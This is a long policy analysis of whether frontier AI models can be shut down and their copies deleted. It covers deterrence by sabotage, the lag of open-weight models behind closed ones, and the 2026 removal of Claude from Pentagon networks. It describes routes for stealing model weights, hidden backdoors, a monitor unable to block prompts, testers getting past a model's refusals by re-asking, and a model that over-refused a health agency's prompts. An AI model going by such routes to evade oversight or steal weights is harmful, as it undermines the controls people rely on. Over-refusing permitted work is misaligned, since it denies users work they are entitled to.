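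MAIM also barely addresses the use of the small copy itself, for example in a cyberattack. A rival that could not find the machine would have to threaten punishment after an attack, which would require knowing whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on tracing attacks, because states act before a project is complete. That is a reasonable answer for a data centre under observation, but not for a machine that nobody has found. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that advanced AI could imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers.

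Threats of punishment may still have some effect. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and that nobody has brought down the American power grid with one. Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Chinese hackers have got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. This suggests that fear of retaliation may deter countries from destructive attacks without stopping them from preparing for such attacks, which includes keeping a copy of a model.

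### What critics say about the proposal, and the replies

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND questioned whether a state would give in to the threat of sabotage. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they observe that a state that halts its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to continue, because that state must spend research money on protection, has a reason to avoid the riskiest methods, and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This reply is reasonable, but it supports only the smaller claim that the threat would slow a rival and make its intentions clearer, not that it would make the rival stop.

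Much of the criticism concerns whether states can observe each other's AI progress. MIRI's essay argues that the plan is circular: states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when the threat should apply. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published by a magazine that Hendrycks edits, warns that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or might miss a new method that needs few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors. Spies close enough to judge a rival's progress could also steal its work.

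Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness, because states can clarify their limits as they go, through talks and the early, milder steps of escalation. They also say most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. MIRI doubts that anyone can count on having that long, and expects states to approach the line in small increments, none of which would seem to justify an attack. The replies work better for large projects that change gradually, such as visible data centres, than for a hidden copy, because a state has to find a copy before it can assess its purpose or discuss it with the other side.

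Sabotage may only delay AI projects. MIRI's essay describes war games, in which its author took part, where the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but neither stopped, even though they could use unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks and sometimes physical strikes. The essay acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players in a game do not face real losses. Still, the result fits the point about saved versions. Hendrycks and Khoja need MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can agree on something they can verify, so a long enough delay would be sufficient.

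Wildeford and Delaney worry more about what follows an attack. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore be afraid to carry out its threat, or might carry it out and start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that clear rules for escalation reduce them. They are partly right, since a frightened government could attack a data centre even without MAIM. But a government that adopts MAIM will also prepare the attack in advance and teach its officials to see it as normal, which could make them quicker to attack.

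Delaney, writing alone, put numbers on the disagreement. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would take action that delays American development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is then about 25 per cent. These figures are one person's guesses, and he treats the three steps as largely independent. Delaney adds that even if the arrangement took hold, whether it lasted or some country attempted a secret breakout would depend crucially on verification. A government that chose deterrence because it distrusted inspectors would therefore still need them.

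MIRI would keep deterrence but set the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier for outsiders to observe than research is. Several of the RAND critics propose alternatives that depend less on attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would have the United States make itself harder to harm, so that a rival would gain less from a lead in AI. In the two-state example, that means reducing the loss of 10. If defences cut it to 3, below the cost of keeping a copy, each state would do better to delete its own copy whatever the other did.

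## The case for preparing defences because spread cannot be prevented

Making a country harder to harm, as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, would also work against a copy that nobody has found. A third group of researchers would make this the main response to the misuse of AI. They expect other developers to match any dangerous model soon after it appears, so deleting it would remove the danger only briefly. They think governments should use the time gained from controls to build defences.

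### Why removing one model would not be enough

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish policies that change what AI can do, or who can get it, from policies that reduce the damage once a capability has spread. They call the second kind adaptation, a term also used in climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

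Controlling access gets harder as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A government trying to contain GPT-3's abilities would have had to supervise all 29 organisations.

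In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The frontier stays expensive because the newest models use the most chips, while a fixed ability gets cheaper every year. She compares controlling a fixed ability to controlling uranium if the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

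Followers can train their own models, download open-weight ones, or use distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of distilling from Anthropic. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on the method. Shutting a model down would stop followers from collecting more of its outputs, but they would keep any they already had.

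Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power and water companies rework their security, and use the best models to build defensive software. To prepare for biological attacks, they could stockpile protective equipment, monitor outbreaks better, and get suppliers of made-to-order DNA to screen customers and orders. She offers these ideas as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

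Bernardi and colleagues sort defensive measures by the point at which they interrupt an attack. Better detection and a credible threat of prosecution might discourage an attack on a power grid, stronger network security might make it fail, and spare equipment and repair plans would limit the damage if it succeeded. These measures give a grid operator the same protection whether the attacker downloaded a model, stole one or kept one after a shutdown.

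The best historical evidence comes from software security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Open-weight models can also help defenders. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that when attackers broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, closed models refused to help the company respond, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

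The precedent is only partly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a time when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the next transition.

### How far behind the followers are

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. They compared models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, they took the leading open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of resampled comparisons. If it must have the higher score outright,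 the lag grows to six months.

The gap may be longer than even six months. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers tune them to the public ones, and that companies do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show.

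In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. In the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, and the testers got past its occasional refusals by asking again. In 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

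UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, so they cannot be used to estimate how soon open-weight models will match closed ones in biology. The results also don't show when trailing models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen.

A model's average score can also understate how useful it is to an attacker. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

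Later estimates of the lag range from three to nine months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies the six-to-seven-month figure to GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. These estimates use different tests and definitions of catching up, so they cannot show whether the lag is growing.

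Small groups face a longer wait, because they may be unable to run the best open-weight model when it is released. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Mozilla put the general lag at about 4.4 months, but its set-up for Kimi K3 needs 64 or more chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

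All these figures rest on the assumption that followers will keep publishing their weights. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's staff guessed in *China's Mythos Moment* what would happen when a Chinese developer matched Mythos. Three put the chance of open release at 20, 35 and 45 per cent, and all three thought it at least as likely that ministries and large companies would get the model first. A fourth thought it most likely that the state would keep the model for itself. Either course could delay criminals' access, but in both scenarios Chinese intelligence uses the model against foreign networks while everyone else waits for access.

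### Comparing the lag with the time needed to defend

Let *L* be the lag in months and *D* the months defenders need to deploy a defence, both counted from the day the first capable model appears. If *D* is smaller than *L*, defenders finish *L* − *D* months before the ability spreads. If *D* is larger, attackers have *D* − *L* months in which some targets are still undefended. Toner gives no deployment times, so the values of *D* used here are only illustrative.

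Most defences reach their users gradually. Suppose one protects an equal number of systems each month and covers them all after *D* months. If followers catch up after *L* months, a share of 1 − *L*/*D* is still unprotected. Across all systems, the average time open to attack is (*D* − *L*)²/2*D* months.

| Months to deploy | If the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none open | none open |
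| 12 | 67% open at first, 2.7 months on average | 25% open at first, 0.4 months on average |
| 24 | 83% open at first, 8.3 months on average | 63% open at first, 4.7 months on average |

Five more months of lag make no difference to a software patch that takes three months to install. They cut average exposure by 86 per cent for a programme that takes a year and by 44 per cent for one that takes two years. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if controls can delay spread by only a few months, investing in resilience is the urgent priority. The table supports this, but also shows that those few months could be very valuable for a defence that is nearly ready. The averages understate the danger when attackers can pick out the weakest target.

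Defenders can also gain time by starting earlier. If testers can predict an ability three months before it arrives, that helps defenders as much as a three-month delay in its spread. Toner therefore favours better forecasting as well as limited delays to release.

A retained copy removes the lag for whoever holds it. If an armed force has the model from the first day and the defence programme takes a year, the force's targets are exposed for an average of six months. Once the defences are finished, the copy loses much of its value against those targets, even if nobody finds it. But defenders may need a comparable model to finish the defences. A shutdown that took the model away from hospitals and power companies while an army secretly kept it would lengthen *D* without making the attacker any less capable.

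### Attacks without a timely defence

For some attacks, no plausible lag is long enough to prepare a defence. Work on a vaccine for a new pathogen cannot start until somebody has identified the pathogen, so the delay begins when the attack happens rather than when the model appears. General preparations, such as drugs that work against many viruses, can begin earlier but may take years.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that, besides information, a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make these harder to get now by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. This is a good answer for a small group that has to buy what it needs, but a much weaker one for a state weapons programme, which may be able to make its own DNA and may already employ skilled staff.

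Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because societies have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people.

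Governments may also waste the time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies. They want to repair ordinary policymaking rather than resort to emergency powers, but the repair could take longer than the buffer lasts. A slow government may find it easier to restrict a few companies than to protect thousands of hospitals.

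### Whether a halt would stop the followers

Every measured lag comes from a period when followers were free to train what they liked. The halt that Barnett describes would bind them too, which could slow them considerably. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months before. Training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eleventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. That fits Toner's argument that followers can catch up cheaply. But it is also nearly six times the training limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so nobody could lawfully have trained Kimi K2.5 under that agreement.

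The limit would not be effective for long if research continued. A model like Kimi K2.5 would fit under the limit after about five months at the fastest rate of improvement Barnett cites, and after about nineteen months at the slowest. If the halt's restrictions on research failed, the halt would only have provided a longer buffer.

Some evidence suggests that weaker measures can slow followers. Tom's Hardware attributes its nine-month estimate to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and to better protection against distillation. It also cites a Reuters report that the maker of GLM had postponed releases for lack of chips. The evidence is thin because American models also improved sharply around the same time, which would widen the gap whatever happened in China.

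Kapoor and Narayanan object that lasting control would need increasingly intrusive rules, including licences for new models and restrictions on open weights, and that a single cheaper training method could still defeat it. Toner's view is closer to Barnett's than her title suggests. She thinks chip export controls could realistically limit how many developers reach the frontier, but not stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

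Kimi K3's weights are already public, so governments would have to defend against what it can do even if they agreed to stop all further training.

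## Whether an order to stop reaches a military's copy: Claude at the Pentagon in 2026

In February 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and it took just over seven months to announce that it had done so. A closed model supplied to one customer should be much easier to withdraw than weights that anyone may download, which no government can recall. This should be especially true when the customer is an armed force and the order comes from its commander-in-chief.

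The 2026 dispute over Claude at the Pentagon is the best-documented case of an attempt to take a frontier model away from a military, largely because Anthropic sued and both sides had to give evidence in court. The dispute was about a contract, but the evidence covers who can turn off a model on a classified network and how strongly staff resist giving up a model they depend on, both of which would matter in any shutdown.

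### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 it had Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers. Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits were in place when the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

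In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to stay within the law would permit too much, because AI can piece together information about Americans in ways that lawmakers did not foresee.

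Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, replied that federal law and department policy already barred both uses. In an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), he added that people have to trust the military "to do the right thing". He also objected to how exceptions would work, later testifying that Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to ask for one. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, arguing that a supplier of mission-critical AI makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful uses.

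If the law already barred both uses, the Pentagon would have lost little by repeating the ban in a contract. The two sides may have meant different things by surveillance. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cites a source who said that Michael made a last-minute offer by telephone that would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data, some of it bought from brokers. Anthropic's position also had a weakness, because its limits were only written terms and it had no way of seeing whether the Pentagon observed them.

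### An order to stop that kept the model running

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept the new term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth never carried out the second threat, but it shows that a government that wants to keep a model may have legal means to compel its developer's help.

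Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that used it heavily six months to do so. He also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. Hegseth added that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. An agency that reaches a model over a network can stop using it just by closing the connection.

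Sources disagree about when the designation took effect because Hegseth and his department made it in stages. He signed a written determination dated 3 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, used that date in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced the decision on 5 March (Fortune, 2026). Hegseth relied on two laws, both meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court.

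Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then gave the whole department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates her memo to 6 March and Judge Lin dates it to 5 March, so the deadline fell on 1 or 2 September, a few days after Hegseth's deadline. The memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. Applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The uses that could qualify for an exemption were therefore the ones in which a retained copy would be most worrying.

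The order also restricted contractors less than its wording suggested. Davies told them to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. But according to *ICYMI*, the law firm Wiley's summary of the litigation, government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid that separately. Without such a ban, the Pentagon could delete every copy of the model and still rely on new code that Claude had written.

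### No off switch on a classified network

The Pentagon's reasons for the designation came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change how it behaved during a military operation. He also wrote that the model might contain hidden backdoors and could "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data.

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit on 22 April, Anthropic answered that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to change or stop a running model. A deployed copy is static, so Claude could not drift in the way Michael described. Anthropic also cannot send it an update the way a phone maker would. It has to train a new model and deliver that as a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it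 in operations.

Anthropic cannot watch the deployed copy either. Claude Gov runs with a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the company cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the monitor cannot block anything. If an officer used Claude for something the contract prohibited, the model might refuse because Anthropic had trained it to, but Anthropic would not find out.

The government's argument changed as the case went on. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* describes a hearing on 19 May at which the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke mainly of trust and of the prospect that Anthropic would add new red lines. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the question of a kill switch, since the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. He added that the Pentagon would soon need a newer model. By August, Judge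 Lin wrote, the government had "backed away" from its claim about backdoors, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models.

The revised argument is better than the original because a developer shapes a model's behaviour before delivering it, and those choices remain in the files. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nobody suggested malice, but a developer that wanted to restrict a customer could do so in the same way. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, tests it first, and had produced no evidence that its tests would miss a planted flaw. That was enough to decide the lawsuit, so she did not have to settle the scientific question of whether tests can find every hidden behaviour.

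A developer loses control of a copy of its model when it delivers the files, so Anthropic could not have switched off Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. It could have withheld new models and technical support, but the existing copy would have kept working.

Deleting that copy is up to whoever runs the machines, and that may not be the Pentagon. Anthropic delivers its models to the department or to a main contractor, and Claude Gov reached its users through other companies' platforms. An order to delete the copy might therefore have to bind cloud providers and contractors as well as the Pentagon.

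A developer could in principle build a model that stops working unless someone renews its permission to run. Few armed forces would accept such a model, since an enemy might trigger the shutdown. Suppliers also have a commercial reason not to offer one. Michael cited the mere suspicion of a kill switch as grounds for blacklisting Anthropic, so any company that installed one would confirm his fear.

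### Why removal took seven months

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that it was mainly used to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarising findings and picking out patterns faster than an analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, sometimes with less than four hours before the next strike. He was describing AI-assisted targeting as a whole, with a person still involved in the decisions, so his figures do not show Claude's share of the work.

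Much of that work ran through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the data company Palantir operates. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, describes how analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage, and how the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential targets. The system also helped staff prepare one-page reports for their superiors.

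To replace Claude, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. A Reuters report carried by Military Times found that Maven used many prompts and automated sequences of tasks that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose the agents they had made to search large datasets. Some staff went back to doing such searches by hand in Microsoft Excel.

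Replacement systems also need official approval before they can run on military networks. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon says it finished the whole job in little more than seven months, so his estimate was too long for at least most of the work. It helped that the department had approved xAI, the maker of the Grok models, for classified work in the same week as Trump's order, and that OpenAI signed a deal soon afterwards.

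Some staff delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Others complied because, as one official put it, nobody wanted to end a career over this. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and several clearly preferred Claude, so they may have exaggerated how hard it was to replace, though exaggerating would also be evidence that they were reluctant to give it up.

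Mixed court rulings gave Pentagon staff another reason to wait. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the orders she was reviewing but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other law, which left enough of the policy in force for the removal to continue. The judges did not want to manage how the department obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology.

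The department was still able to get a new model during the phase-out. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, more than five weeks after Trump's order, and Judge Lin cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it that month. A source told the BBC, whose report MyJoyOnline republished, that Pentagon employees used Claude tools throughout the dispute, including Mythos. A military can therefore receive a better version of a model while phasing out an older one, if the supplier is willing.

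Accounts of the final weeks differ. Michael told Vincent and other reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said that staff were still using Claude in the last days of September or soon after, for intelligence and for operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven.

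These accounts can be partly reconciled. The unfinished 10 per cent could explain most of the late use, and the BBC's sources do not clearly place Claude inside Maven in that final week. The account of Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, is harder to reconcile. She told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made quick removal difficult, and she took the October announcement as a sign of how painful the process had been. Palantir may have moved Maven's main functions off Claude while some users kept tools that still depended on it. That would fit both accounts, but the Pentagon has not published an inventory that could confirm it.

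### How a safety shutdown would differ

The people who ordered the removal also commanded the staff who had to carry it out. Trump and Hegseth had said publicly that they wanted Claude gone, and staff who ignored them risked their jobs. If a regulator, a treaty body or the developer ordered a shutdown, the defence secretary might well side with the users. In this respect, seven months is an optimistic estimate of how long a military would take to obey an outside order.

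On the other hand, officials in 2026 had little reason to hurry. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found the email hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk. Officials who believed that a model might help to cause a catastrophe would presumably remove it sooner and accept the disruption. The war with Iran also made this an unusually bad time to remove an intelligence tool, although a future shutdown could easily coincide with a war too.

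The biggest difference from a shutdown that bound every supplier is that the Pentagon could switch to other models. It replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Davies's test for an exemption was whether a viable alternative existed, and after such a shutdown there would often be none. A rule written to allow a few exceptions could then exempt much of the military's most important work.

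A military that depends on a model could therefore end up keeping a copy without anyone planning to. Commanders would ask for more time because their systems did not work without the model, and each extension could look reasonable on its own. Officials would probably find this easier to defend in public than deliberately keeping a copy as insurance against rival governments.

### What became of the deployed copies

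Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, the day Hegseth's six months ran out. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had failed to give it a fair chance to respond. She also repeated that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude from its systems and contracts, as MeriTalk reported.

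On 5 October a defence official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and a spokesperson told MeriTalk the same. That was 39 days after Hegseth's deadline and about five weeks after Davies's. The BBC could not find out why the department was late. Davies may have granted an exemption, but the Pentagon has not said so.

Davies's memo had told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks, which, taken literally, would have meant deleting the working copies. But the official and the spokesperson spoke only about the products' use. They did not say whether anyone had erased the model weights, or what had happened to backups and to copies on contractors' machines. Anthropic declined to comment to the BBC, and it could not have checked for itself anyway because it cannot see into those networks.

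The department would have had ordinary reasons to keep the files for a while. Michael told the California court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it would need the files to do that. Reuters found officials and contractors debating whether to dismantle their Claude systems in a way that would let them quickly resume using Claude if the Pentagon reinstated the company. Reinstatement was still possible in October. Anthropic could still ask the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court to hear its case, and TVN24 reports that Trump had met Amodei twice at the White House the week before the Pentagon's announcement.

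None of this is evidence that the Pentagon kept a copy. It may have deleted every file, and the public record would look the same if it had.

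## How copies leave a developer and whether deletion can be proved

Lawful transfer, as when Anthropic delivered Claude to the Pentagon, is the simplest way for weights to leave a developer. Once the files have passed through a customer's contractors and backup systems, the developer may not know how many copies exist. Other copies leave without permission. An inspector would have to rule out remaining copies from all of these routes before accepting that a model was gone.

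### Routes out of a developer

An outsider can break into the developer's network, and an insider can send the files out or carry them out. Someone who tampers with equipment before the developer installs it can leave a way in. Chips also give off electromagnetic signals and draw power in patterns that can reveal secrets such as encryption keys. Today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against attacks that use these signals and patterns, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy consulted 21 experts. Chip makers keep their designs secret, so independent researchers cannot easily look for weaknesses.

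Distillation leaves the original weights where they are. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the original. A distilled model also has new weights, so an order to destroy every copy of the original might not cover it.

The size of the weight files helps defenders somewhat. IAPS points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights or pass it on by word of mouth. Training methods are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways they could leak, and some methods are simple enough to explain in a short conversation or pick up from a glimpse of a screen.

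Researchers sometimes still keep model weights on laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, though developers are likely to stop this. A deletion order would have to cover these laptops as well as data centres.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out the usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights. The scale ranks defences by the attackers they should stop.

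| Security level | Attacks it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Most of those agencies' top-priority operations |

The last two rows may describe the same agency, and differ in how much it wants the model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes organisations of more than 1,000 people that can work on one target for years. Their hackers might probe the target's network while their spies recruit its staff and a third team tampers with hardware on its way to the building.

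Developers do not publish their security levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the release of Mythos, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, a criminal gang would probably fail to steal a frontier model, but a capable intelligence service that tried seriously might well succeed. IAPS also finds that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Power shortages and slow permits will also push many of them outside the West, where IAPS considers them especially vulnerable.

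Anthropic says in its unusually detailed Frontier Safety Roadmap that it aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, but cannot promise any particular level of protection against future attackers. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow its staff, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had given less attention to the physical security that an isolated site would need.

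It is hard to isolate an AI system while selling access to it. Nevo told AI Frontiers in April 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers could not extract its weights. After a shutdown that ended public service, the developer could completely disconnect its remaining copies.

### Leaks, thefts and distillation campaigns

In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to stop weights shared with a limited group from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. A leak at Anthropic in March 2026 was less serious in this respect because it exposed Claude Code's source code, not any model's weights.

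There is less evidence of theft. An intruder got into OpenAI's systems in 2023, and press reports a year later described the theft of details from staff discussions, not of models. According to IAPS, OpenAI judged that the intruder was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government, so it did not tell the authorities. Most AI companies had no duty to report such incidents, so there may be others that are not public. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) gave a congressional commission examples of how China has acquired American AI, including recruited researchers, smuggled chips and distilled outputs, but named no case of stolen weights.

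Accusations of distillation are much more common. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, testified that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet have all accused Chinese developers of training on their models' outputs. He was unsure whether American law forbids this. It may not count as hacking, copyright infringement or economic espionage under current statutes, and a Senate bill introduced in April 2026 might not resolve the question.

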